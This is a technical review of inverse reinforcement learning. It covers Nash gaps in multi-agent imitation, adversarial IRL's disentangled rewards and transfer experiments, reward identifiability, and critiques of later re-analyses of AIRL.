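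They assume that the demonstrations come from a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. They measure a learned set of policies by its *Nash gap*, the most any one player could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. If the experts visit every state and the learners match their state-action occupancy exactly, the learners recover the equilibrium and the gap is zero. If either condition fails, the gap can be of order 1/(1 − γ), the same order as the largest possible gap.

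One of their examples is a cooperative game with three states, all of which the experts visit equally often. The expert pair always plays (a₁, a₁) and earns an average of 2/3 per step. A learned pair that always plays (a₁, a₂) visits the states with the same frequencies but earns −1 per step. Methods that match only states, as some forms of imitation from observation do, can't distinguish the two pairs.

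The failure over unvisited states is more troubling because it persists even when the learned policy matches the experts' states and actions perfectly. In a two-player game adapted from earlier work by Tang and colleagues, the experts always follow one path, so the demonstrations don't show how one expert would respond if the other player left it. An expert would respond in a way that made leaving the path unprofitable. The learned policy has an occupancy measure of zero in the state reached by leaving, so matching the experts doesn't constrain its actions there, and it may respond in a way that gives the deviating player a large reward.

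The danger is also hard to measure. Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing the smallest Nash gap consistent with a given occupancy error is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even when the whole game is known. They obtain a usable upper bound when each expert's policy is a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the others do. For n players the gap is then at most 2nε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the cloning error, the average distance between learned and expert action probabilities for the worst-imitated player. With two players and γ = 0.9 the bound is 400ε. The gap can never exceed 20, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2. For other games they add a term for how sharply a player's best response can change when the other players change their policies slightly. They argue that entropy bonuses keep this term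 small, but it can be as large as possible even in games where perfect imitation would be safe.

For any one player, the other players' policies are part of the environment's dynamics. An opponent who changes tactics changes the environment, so an imitator that is then exploited has failed to transfer, even if it imitated the demonstrations exactly.

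## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on altered mazes and a disabled robot

GAIL imitates well but doesn't produce a usable reward. GAN-GCL, whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories and has the policy's density built in, retains a reward but is hard to train. Fu and colleagues proposed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), whose discriminator classifies single steps, as GAIL's does, but includes the policy's action probabilities, as GAN-GCL's does. They also separated the reward from the effects of the training environment. With this change, the learned rewards were still useful after they moved a wall in a maze or disabled two of a simulated robot's legs.

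### From trajectories to single steps

A discriminator over whole trajectories has few examples to learn from. Fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each give it only 50 expert examples, while a discriminator over single steps gets 50,000, though the real gain is smaller because neighbouring steps resemble each other. A single score for a whole trajectory also doesn't show which actions were wrong. Fu and colleagues found in their experiments that the trajectory discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor learning signal.

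They therefore applied the same formula to one state-action pair at a time:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

Here f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the current policy's probability for the action, which the algorithm computes and fills in. The formula needs no separate partition function Z, because f can absorb any constant. To get the policy's reward, take the logarithm of D and subtract the logarithm of 1 − D. The denominators cancel, which leaves

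log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy. Maximising this reward therefore maximises the expected sum of f plus causal entropy, which is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert and D is ½ everywhere, just as in GAIL. But in this discriminator, D = ½ means that exp(f) equals π, so f doesn't become constant. It becomes the logarithm of the expert's policy π_E. In the causal-entropy model π_E(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), and so

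f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a).

A is the expert's *advantage*, which measures how good an action is compared with what the expert can expect from that state. For the expert who pulls the left of two levers 80% of the time, GAIL without an entropy bonus ends with the same reward for both levers, while AIRL ends with f = log 0.8 = −0.22 for the left lever and f = log 0.2 = −1.61 for the right. The difference of 1.39 is exactly the difference in reward that explains the expert's choices.

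Working with single steps has a cost, though. For a policy that doesn't yet match the expert, the best discriminator is the one that compares occupancy measures, ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Setting this equal to the formula above and solving for f gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)),

where ρ(s) is how often each policy visits the state. The second term is useful during training because it draws the policy towards states that the expert visits more often. But it also means that the ideal f changes as the policy changes, whereas the ideal cost in GAN-GCL stays the same whatever the policy is. If training stops before the visits agree, part of f reflects the shortcomings of the last policy instead of the expert's preferences.

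The proof that AIRL solves the maximum-entropy problem has a similar restriction. Fu and colleagues show that the discriminator's gradient matches the maximum-entropy gradient when the policy is already optimal for the current reward, which is rarely true in the middle of training. The analysis in *f-IRL* suggests that the importance weights in both GAN-GCL and AIRL may be biased.

### Two routes to a goal

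An advantage works well as a reward in the environment where AIRL learned it, but it can be useless elsewhere. Suppose an agent at a junction can reach a goal in two steps by going left or in five by going right. Each step has a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and once the agent has entered a route it can only go forward. Then Q is −2 for going left and −5 for going right, and V = log(e⁻² + e⁻⁵) = −1.951. The expert goes left about 95% of the time. The advantages at the junction are −0.049 for left and −3.049 for right. Along both routes the agent has only one possible move, so the advantage is zero.

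These numbers contain no trace of the goal. They record only that the expert preferred left to right at the junction.

If the left-hand route is then blocked, an agent that tries it bumps into a wall and stays at the junction. An agent retrained on the true reward with the same entropy bonus still behaves sensibly. It goes right 63% of the time at each attempt and bumps into the wall 0.6 times on average. An agent retrained on the advantage instead bumps into the wall about 20 times on average before it takes the open route. If the agent is retrained on the advantage without the entropy bonus, the best policy in a 50-step episode is to push against the wall until time runs out, because each bump gives a reward of −0.049 and going right gives −3.049.

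The number 20 is no accident, because the retrained agent acts exactly as the expert did before anyone blocked the route. This holds in any environment. If the reward is log π_E and the agent also gets the usual entropy bonus, its objective is

E_π[Σ (log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s))] = −E_π[Σ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_E(·|s))].

The right side is never positive, and it is zero when the agent copies π_E. The dynamics affect only which states the agent visits, so they don't change the optimal policy. Retraining on a perfectly learned advantage therefore reproduces the expert's old policy, with more computation than cloning it directly. If the right-hand route had taken twelve steps instead of five, the agent would have bumped into the wall about 22,000 times.

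Reward shaping explains where the information about the goal went. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The advantage is the true reward with exactly such a term added, where Φ is the value function V:

A(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

At the junction, the advantage of going left is −1 − 1 + 1.951 = −0.049. The second −1 is the value of the square just inside the left-hand route. Blocking the route stops the agent from reaching that square, but a function of only s and a still includes the square's value because the next state is not one of its inputs.

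Fu and colleagues make the same point with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent returns to S from either. The true reward is +1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B. Moving these rewards a step earlier, to the choice between a and b, does not change the best behaviour. But if a later leads to B instead, an agent trained on the moved rewards keeps choosing a and receives a true reward of −1 each round.

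### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. To learn one, they split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function g is the reward to keep, and h is meant to absorb the shaping. The terms in h have the form that Ng and colleagues identified. The discriminator is the same except that f(s,a,s') replaces f(s,a). The function g can also take the action as an input, but the recovery theorem applies only if g depends on the state alone.

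The theorem is that, under four conditions, g then equals the true reward and h equals the expert's value function, each up to a constant.

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The dynamics are deterministic, so each action in each state has one certain outcome.
- The states are *linked*. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, and links can form chains. Every state must be connected to every other through such a chain.
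- Training reaches the optimum, so that f equals the expert's advantage.

The proof takes a few lines. With deterministic dynamics, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), so at the optimum, for every possible step from s to s',

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Collect everything that depends on s on the left and everything that depends on s' on the right:

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ(V(s') − h(s')).

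The left side doesn't change with the action. So V − h must have the same value at every state that the agent can reach from s in one step. The links carry this equality from one group of states to the next, until V − h has a single value k everywhere. Substituting k back in gives

g(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)k.

With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, for example, the learned reward is 0.1 lower than the true reward in every state. A constant shift doesn't change the best policy as long as episodes can't end early.

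The link condition is often easy to meet. In a maze where the agent may stand still, its next step can leave it on its own square or take it to any neighbouring one. Neighbouring squares are therefore linked, and so is the whole maze if no part of it is sealed off. Fu and colleagues say that all their experimental environments satisfy the condition.

For training to reach the optimum, the equation must hold for every possible step, including steps that the expert rarely takes, so the demonstrations have to be plentiful. The expert must also choose actions at random in the proportions that the causal-entropy model predicts, and the γ in the formula must be the expert's own. Recovery can fail if any of these conditions is not met.

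Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be a function of the state alone. The three-state example supports this for rewards that depend on the state and action. The statement is too strong for rewards that also take the next state as an input, because shaping computed from the state the agent actually reaches is harmless under any dynamics. In the blocked-route example, bumping into the wall would then give a reward of −1 + V(S) − V(S) = −1, where S is the junction, and the agent would learn to go right. Shaping does harm when a function of s and a has the old next state built into it, which can't happen with a state-only g.

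### The algorithm

1. Start with a random policy and untrained functions g and h.
2. Run the policy and record its steps (s, a, s').
3. Train g and h together, by ordinary binary classification, to tell the expert's steps from the policy's.
4. Give each step the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is f(s,a,s') − log π(a|s), and improve the policy with any reinforcement learning method.
5. Go back to step 2. At the end, keep the policy for use in the same environment and g for use in others.

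On the continuous control tasks, Fu and colleagues trained the policy with TRPO, as Ho and Ermon had. They also trained the discriminator on rollouts from the last 20 rounds to reduce forgetting, which Luo and colleagues later measured in GAIL. Fu and colleagues claim this helps somewhat.

For the continuous tasks, g was a linear function of its inputs, while h was a neural network with two hidden layers. Most of the flexibility was therefore in h, which is discarded. Making g linear keeps it from absorbing a complicated shaping term, but also from representing a complicated reward.

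### Sixteen random states

The simplest test used problems small enough to compute everything exactly. Each had 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The true reward was 1 for any action in state 0, and the agent always began in state 1. Both g and h were tables with one entry per input, and soft value iteration replaced trial-and-error learning.

AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when it also depended on the action. Fu and colleagues then drew a new set of transition probabilities and found the best policy for each learned reward. The state-only reward gave optimal performance, while the state-action reward gave a policy only marginally better than choosing at random. This is expected from the KL argument, because the state-action reward produces a policy close to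 the expert's old one, and the old choices have no particular advantage when every action leads somewhere new.

If the transitions were random in the usual sense, with several possible outcomes for each action, the theorem's determinism condition didn't hold, so AIRL's recovery of the right reward goes beyond what the theorem guarantees. Fu and colleagues give no proof for such environments, only the observation that f(s,a,s') is a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

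### The moved wall and the disabled ant

In the maze task, a point moves in two dimensions towards a goal behind a wall. The path around the wall is on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the other task, a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" learns to run in one direction. For the test, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank its two front legs, so the old gait no longer worked.

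Every method except GAIL learned a reward in the original environment, which was then fixed and used to train a new policy in the altered environment. GAIL has no reward to retrain on, so its finished policy was transferred directly. The scores are average true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Inputs to the learned reward | Maze with the wall moved | Ant with two legs disabled |
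|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy moved unchanged | No reward | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | Not learned | −8.45 | 315.5 |

On the maze, state-only AIRL did almost as well as the true reward. Every other method failed, and the state-action version of AIRL scored about the same as the transferred GAIL policy. Fu and colleagues explain that the state-action rewards favored the path the agent had taken in training, which the wall now blocked. Both the failure and the similarity to a copied policy are what we would expect from the two-route example.

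The original ant runs sideways, but the retrained, disabled ant first turns its body and then drags itself along with its two hind legs. Fu, Luo and Levine describe this movement on their project page as crawling backwards. No demonstration contained anything like it, because the expert never needed to move that way. The learned reward therefore led the agent to behaviour that it couldn't have learned by copying the expert.

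However, the ant's score of 130.3 is only 41% of the 315.5 that the true reward produced. On a scale where the transferred GAIL policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 1, state-only AIRL scores 0.98 on the maze and 0.51 on the ant. Fu and colleagues claim that their rewards still produce "optimal or near-optimal behavior", which fits the maze but not the ant. The learned reward made the ant move forward when it otherwise wouldn't have, so it did transfer, but it didn't capture everything in the true reward.

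Any gap between GAIL and AIRL could come from practice alone, because GAIL's policy never trained with the disabled legs, while the AIRL policies trained on the altered body from the start. Comparing the two versions of AIRL isolates the quality of the reward, since they had the same practice and differed in whether the reward could depend on the action. Their scores differ by 22 points on the maze and 172 on the ant.

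GAN-GCL's results are less informative because, as Fu and colleagues point out, it didn't learn a good reward even for the original tasks. Its state-only version transferred as badly as its state-action version, but we can't tell from this whether a well-trained reward over whole trajectories would transfer.

The linear g may have helped in the ant task. The task mostly rewards forward speed, and if speed is among the observed quantities, a linear function can represent that part of the reward with a single weight. Fu and colleagues didn't report results with a more flexible g, so we can't say how much of the success depends on g being linear.

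### Later attempts at the same tasks

Other researchers have had mixed results with the altered ant. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a variant of AIRL that reuses data from earlier policies to reduce interaction with the environment. It learned to imitate the expert on the custom ant, but after the legs were changed, a new policy failed to relearn the task from the learned reward. The paper describes the altered ant as having two shrunken legs and two enlarged ones, and suggests that the sizes Fu and colleagues chose may have made relearning easier. A body better suited to a task makes any policy for it easier to learn, whatever the reward.

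The quality of the reward that AIRL learns also seems to depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside it. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two common algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from the current policy's rollouts, while soft actor-critic (SAC) also learns from a store of old ones. Either can train the policy during AIRL, and either can train the new policy afterwards, which makes four combinations. The tests covered mazes with altered structure, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long. In one group of tests, both combinations that used PPO during AIRL did better than both that used SAC during AIRL, whichever algorithm then trained the new policy. AIRL can therefore learn rewards of different quality from the same demonstrations, depending on a choice of algorithm that the theorem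 doesn't cover.

When a reimplementation with a different policy optimiser can't reproduce a transfer result, the original result may have been due to luck, or the reimplementation may have learned a worse reward.

### Imitation benchmarks

Fu and colleagues also compared the methods on imitation in an unchanged environment. They call this "testing on the training set" but include it because earlier researchers reported such results. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained with TRPO on the true reward. The scores are again average true rewards over five runs.

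| Task | Random actions | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL, state only | AIRL, state and action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −654.5 | −261.5 | −226.0 | −221.5 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| Ant | −108.1 | 460.6 | 1,358.7 | 1,089.3 | 1,238.6 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | −10.6 | 140.2 | 136.4 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | −988.4 | −670.7 | 1,642.8 | 891.9 | 1,839.8 | 1,811.2 |

AIRL with a state-action reward and GAIL perform similarly on all four tasks, and each does better on two. Ho and Ermon had argued that inferring a reward is an indirect and wasteful way to imitate. In these experiments, AIRL infers one with almost no extra work, because the reward comes from a discriminator that it has to train anyway.

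Although GAN-GCL is mathematically cleaner than AIRL, it did reasonably well only on Pendulum, the simplest of the four tasks. On Swimmer it was no better than random actions. On Half-Cheetah it covered 11% of the distance from random actions to the expert, and on Ant about 35%. The problem was its use of whole trajectories rather than the policy's density in its discriminator, since AIRL's discriminator also includes that density and AIRL trains well.

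### The price of ignoring actions

On Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 when its reward could depend on the action and 891.9 when it couldn't. On a scale where random actions score 0% and the expert scores 100%, this is a drop from 101% to 67%. The losses were much smaller on the other tasks, at about 9 percentage points on Ant, 4 on Pendulum and 2 on Swimmer.

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) give a likely reason in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rewards for locomotion include a penalty for large actions to stop the robot from thrashing about. A function of the state alone can't represent this penalty, so these rewards don't meet the condition that the true reward depend only on the state. Qureshi and colleagues say this rules out state-only rewards for most practical applications.

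The same explanation might account for part of the disabled ant's shortfall, since training without a penalty on effort does nothing to discourage wasted effort, which lowers the policy's true score. But nobody has shown that the penalty explains the gap on Half-Cheetah. If g was linear there too, as the description of the networks suggests, then even the state-action version couldn't penalise strong pushes in both directions, because a linear function that penalises a strong push one way rewards a strong push the other way. The action may have helped the discriminator for some other reason.

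The version of AIRL that transferred imitates worse on every benchmark than the version that failed to transfer. Fu and colleagues summarise AIRL as a method that equals GAIL at imitation and far outperforms it at transfer, but those two claims describe different versions. Someone who wants a robot that runs efficiently on its own body should let the reward depend on the action. Someone who expects the body or the terrain to change has to leave the action out, and accept that the reward will omit any preference the expert has about effort. The demonstrations alone don't determine which choice is right, so the user needs prior knowledge of what the expert cares about.

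Researchers testing *f-IRL* also report that state-only AIRL performed poorly, even after a great deal of tuning. They reimplemented it with SAC and gave it between 1 and 16 demonstrations of simulated locomotion. The smaller number of demonstrations and the different optimiser may both have contributed.

### Keeping the action, and splitting the task

Qureshi and colleagues tried to learn a transferable reward that depends on both state and action. They replaced the free function h with *empowerment*, a measure of how much the agent's choice of action influences what happens next, defined as the largest possible mutual information between the action and the next state. An agent in an open space has more empowerment than one wedged into a corner. They estimated empowerment using an additional network that predicts the action from the states before and after it. Including empowerment in the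 policy's training also discourages the policy from fitting the few demonstrations too closely.

They ran both transfer tasks, the moved passage and the crippled ant, and report that their rewards transferred significantly better than those of existing methods. Their method imitated about as well as GAIL and as AIRL with a state-action reward, and significantly better than state-only AIRL.

These results are encouraging, but the case for the method rests on experiments because the recovery theorem doesn't support it. In AIRL, h must become the value function for g to recover the reward without shaping terms, and h is free to do so. This method replaces h with empowerment, which is a different quantity. If the discriminator still drives f to the expert's advantage, the reward function has to make up the difference between value and empowerment. It can then encode the old dynamics, because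 it takes the action as an input.

*oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to *options*. An option is a sub-policy with its own rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the gap in the wall", and a higher-level policy chooses among the options. The method learns a separate state-only reward and discriminator for each option, on the theory that rewards for parts of a task should be simpler and transfer more easily. On an ant with one shortened leg, oIRL with four options scored 167.1, compared with 134.3 for ordinary AIRL and 335.4 for training on the true reward. When all the ant's legs were twice as long, both methods failed. Four options scored −1.7 and AIRL scored −11.6, compared with 142.9 for the true reward. The gains were larger on tasks with obvious stages. When a long-legged ant had to push a block aside to reach its target, four options scored 0.55, AIRL scored 0.02 and the true reward scored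 0.90.

These experiments transferred the trained *policy* to the new environment instead of training a new one on the learned rewards. They test whether a policy made of options performs better with an unfamiliar body, and it apparently does. Fu and colleagues had transferred the policy directly only for GAIL, to show what happens without a learned reward.

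## When demonstrations determine the reward, and when they do not

More rollouts or a better optimiser can fix a failed transfer only if the demonstrations contain enough information to determine the reward, and often they don't. Many rewards explain the same policy. In some environments, part of the reward can't be recovered from demonstrations even when it depends only on the state. The expert also may not choose actions in the way the learning method assumes.

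### The rewards behind one policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked what an observer could infer from perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus entropy, and that the observer also knows the dynamics and the discount factor. Pick any function v of the state. Exactly one reward then makes the observed policy π_E optimal and has v as its value function:

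r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')].

Setting v to zero gives log π_E, the advantage that AIRL learns when its reward can depend on the action. Every other v adds a shaping term. With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 64 unknown rewards. The policy gives only 48 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. The remaining 16 unknowns are the values of v.

A finite horizon can help determine the reward. With one step left, the expert has almost no future to consider, so its choices reveal immediate rewards, and comparing them with earlier choices reveals how it values later rewards. Kim, Garg, Shiragur and Ermon analysed this case for deterministic dynamics in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random dynamics. If the dynamics are deterministic, the expert can stay in its starting state, and every state is at most d steps away, then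 a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. On a 10-by-10 grid, starting from a corner, this is 19 steps. The observer must know the reward for the final state, and the reward must not change over time. If it can change from step to step, any sequence of value functions fits the policy again, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. GAIL and AIRL normally fit one policy for all time steps, so they don't use the differences between early and late choices.

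### A second environment, or a less patient expert

Suppose accepting an offer changes the expert's immediate reward by x and its reward one step later by y, after which the episode ends. An expert with γ = 0.9 accepts 69% of the time, so the log-odds of accepting are x + 0.9y = 0.8. This is consistent with x = −1 and y = 2, but also with x = 0.8 and y = 0. If the later reward were removed, the expert would accept 27% of the time in the first case and still 69% in the second. A second expert with the same reward but γ = 0.5 accepts half the time, so x + 0.5y = 0. The two equations together have only one solution, x = −1 and y = 2.

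Cao and colleagues prove more generally that the behaviour of two experts who share a reward but differ in their discount factors or dynamics determines that reward up to a constant, provided the two settings are different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the settings are too similar if one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same function, because both experts' behaviour is then consistent with that function too. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from the same condition, which one can check by computing the rank of a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics.

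Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that a recovered reward transfers exactly to a broad range of new dynamics if and only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Their 2024 paper, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the rank condition does little to ensure transfer when the observer has a finite set of demonstrations instead of the experts' exact policies.

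Their example has two states, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. In the first environment the actions have no effect. In the second, one action in the bad state raises the chance of staying there from 25% to 25% + β, and nothing else depends on the action. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. But if β is 0.01, an expert with the true reward takes that action 49.8% of the time, and one with the opposite reward takes it 50.2% of the time. Telling the two experts apart takes about 50,000 recorded choices in that state. In a new environment where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, an agent trained on the true reward stays 66% of the time, compared with 36% for one trained on the opposite reward.

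Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which measure how far apart the shaping terms of the two environments lie. If the angles are large enough and both experts are nearly optimal for the learned reward, the loss from transferring that reward to any other dynamics is bounded. With a single expert, they guarantee transfer only under small changes in the dynamics. This result is more useful for planning an experiment, because it implies that two very different environments help more than many similar ones.

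### States that alternate

AIRL tries to resolve the ambiguity in the reward using demonstrations from one expert, by making the reward depend only on the state. Its theorem for recovering the reward requires all states to be linked through common predecessors, and recovery can fail in a simple environment where they aren't.

A robot moves on a board of alternating white and black squares. At each step it must move to a neighbouring square, which is always the other colour. The squares it can reach in one step from any given square are therefore all the same colour, so no chain of links connects the white squares (group X) to the black ones (group Y). The true reward is 1 on one black square, the goal, and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

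Adding 0.9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1 from that of every black one doesn't change the robot's behaviour. Starting on white, the additions are 0.9, then −1 discounted to −0.9, and so on in pairs that cancel. Starting on black, they sum to −1. The robot's choices don't affect either total. AIRL's discriminator can't detect the change either, because h can offset it by being 1 lower than the expert's value function on black squares and equal to it on white ones. No number of demonstrations or rollouts on this board can distinguish the two rewards.

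Suppose the robot can now stand still. Under the true reward, it would go to the goal and stay there, earning 1 per step. Under the altered reward, the goal is worth 1 − 1 = 0 and any white square is worth 0.9, so the robot stops on a white square, where it collects 0.9 per step but earns a true reward of zero. If the expert could have stood still on even one square during the demonstrations, that square would have linked the two colours.

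The formula of Cao and colleagues leads to a more general test. Two state-only rewards that explain the same policy differ by w(s) − γE[w(s')] for some function w. Since this difference can't depend on the action, the expected next value of w must be the same for every action available in a state. If only constant functions have this property, the demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant. With deterministic dynamics the test reduces to AIRL's linked-states condition, but it also covers random dynamics. In the 16-state problems on which Fu and colleagues tested AIRL, comparing the four actions gives 48 equations for 16 unknowns, and with randomly drawn probabilities only constants solve them. The demonstrations therefore determined the reward in those tests, although AIRL's theorem assumes deterministic dynamics. It doesn't follow that AIRL's training finds that reward.

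### A wrong model of the demonstrator

All these results assume an expert who maximises reward plus entropy, which people often don't do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for *some* reward under the maximum-entropy model, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. The paper cites work by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate on such misspecification, and notes that under a wrong model the fitted reward is still well defined but may not be the reward behind the agent's behaviour.

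For example, the expert who accepted the offer half the time had a discount factor of 0.5. A learner who knows that the offer costs 1 now but assumes γ = 0.9 would solve −1 + 0.9y = 0 and conclude that the later payment is worth 1.11, a little over half its true value of 2. The learned reward still reproduces the expert's choices exactly. A wrong assumption about the size of the expert's random errors matters less, because it multiplies the whole reward by a constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

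Mistakes that demonstrators repeat are harder to correct. Suppose nine novices always pull the right-hand lever out of habit, and one careful person pulls the left-hand lever 90% of the time. If all ten people pull equally often, the left lever gets 9% of the pulls. A maximum-entropy learner then estimates that the right lever's reward is higher by log(0.91/0.09), or about 2.3, and adding more novices with the same habit would increase this difference.

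Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the probability model with a declared limit, ε, on how far each demonstrator's return can fall below the best possible. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their own limit. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, so that the limits have a fixed scale. In the lever example, the careful person could have a limit of 0.1 and the novices 0.6. If the right lever were better by m, the careful person would lose 0.9m, so m can be at most 0.11. If the left lever were better, the novices would lose the whole difference, which can therefore be at most 0.6. The novices' data now limits the left lever's lead but can't override the careful person's data, however many novices there are.

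Additional demonstrators can only shrink the set of surviving rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is guaranteed to shrink it if the demonstrator's limit is less than α/N, where α is the share of its time spent on state-action pairs that nobody has yet visited, and N is the number of pairs already visited. With N = 50 and α = 10%, the limit must be below 0.002, a strict requirement. They also bound how suboptimal the truly optimal policy can look under a surviving reward. If some mixture of the demonstrators visits states and actions with nearly the same frequencies as the optimal policy, the bound is the mixture's distance from that policy plus its average limit. Another theorem requires only that the demonstrators vary enough for each bad reward to violate at least one demonstrator's constraint, even if no demonstrator is near-optimal.

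They construct datasets that make this first bound arbitrarily small, while a maximum-entropy estimator stays wrong by a fixed amount, even with a separate noise level for each demonstrator. An estimator based on ranking the demonstrators also stays wrong by a fixed amount. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and the method has the weakness that somebody must supply the limits. A limit that is too strict excludes the true reward, while loose limits leave many rewards possible. A constant reward always survives, since every policy is optimal for it, so the method needs extra criteria to pick a useful reward. The theory also covers only a single fixed environment, so it doesn't address transfer to new dynamics.

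### Two re-analyses of AIRL

Two papers from 2024 defend AIRL against reports that it imitates and transfers poorly. They share two authors and a set of transfer experiments. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first tested imitation by training AIRL's policy with SAC on four simulated locomotion tasks, making several policy updates for each discriminator update. This version learned faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert's performance. They argue that a good policy can't come from a bad reward, so better imitation should bring a better reward. Their own transfer tests contradict this, because the rewards learned with SAC transferred badly.

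They offer a theorem to explain the failure. It assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the expert maximises it *without* an entropy bonus, and that SAC, which adds a bonus with weight α, nonetheless reproduces the expert's policy from the learned reward. The learned reward then contains the extra term

γα E[log π_E(a'|s')],

averaged over the next state and the expert's next action. This term depends on the expert's policy, and so on the old dynamics. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one should learn the reward with PPO, which they treat as having no entropy bonus, and use SAC only to train the new policy.

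The algebra is simple, but its assumptions are hard to reconcile. Without an entropy bonus, some deterministic policy is always optimal. For a deterministic expert, log π_E is log 1 = 0, so the extra term vanishes. SAC also can't reproduce such a policy exactly, because its entropy bonus keeps some randomness in every choice. Using PPO inside AIRL doesn't avoid the entropy bonus, because the reward that AIRL gives the policy optimiser, f − log π, already includes one. SAC adds its own, so it counts entropy twice. This may well distort the learned reward, but an implementation could avoid it by giving SAC f alone, with an entropy weight of 1.

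*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains the same results differently. It argues that methods that reuse old data must use a probability ratio to correct for the difference between the old and current policies, and that the variance of this ratio destabilises reward learning. This explanation doesn't describe the two algorithms being compared, because SAC doesn't apply such a ratio to its stored data, while PPO does use one but limits its size.

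Both papers also replace AIRL's linked-states condition with one about P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy. They claim that, as the discount factor γ approaches 1, AIRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant if P − I has rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The later paper calls this condition necessary and sufficient.

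The alternating board is a counterexample. If each colour is treated as a single state, then under P the agent always moves from X to Y and from Y to X. The matrix P − I has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so its rank is 1, which is |S| − 1. The rank condition therefore holds, but the demonstrations don't determine the reward. The proof goes wrong when it averages over the expert's actions. Demonstrations can determine a state-only reward because different actions from one state lead to different states, and averaging discards these differences. This leaves an equation relating two unknowns, the shaping function and the error in the reward. The rank condition shows only that a given error corresponds to one shaping function, up to a constant, not that the error is zero.

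The condition isn't necessary either. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the agent can't leave the first or third and moves from the second to each of the three with probability 1/3. P − I has rank 1 instead of 2, and they say AIRL must fail. But if the agent has three actions in the second state, each of which always leads to a different one of the three states, all three are linked and the original theorem applies.

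The later paper uses random matrix theory to argue that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. It proves that if each row of P is drawn at random, with all probability distributions equally likely, then P − I has exactly one singular value equal to zero. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches different directions, and the rank is the number that aren't zero.) The others are within order |S|^(−1/4) of 1, far from zero, so the rank is |S| − 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result. The proof also covers environments where obstacles rule out some moves from a small number of states.

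This is informative about random matrices, but they don't resemble the environments in which AIRL runs. With 2,500 states, a random transition matrix lets the agent jump from any state to any other. In a 50-by-50 maze, the agent can reach at most five squares in one step, so nearly every entry in each row is zero. In the simulations, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers grew wider. Random environments with several different actions probably do determine a state-only reward, but this follows from the test that compares actions, not from the rank of P − I.

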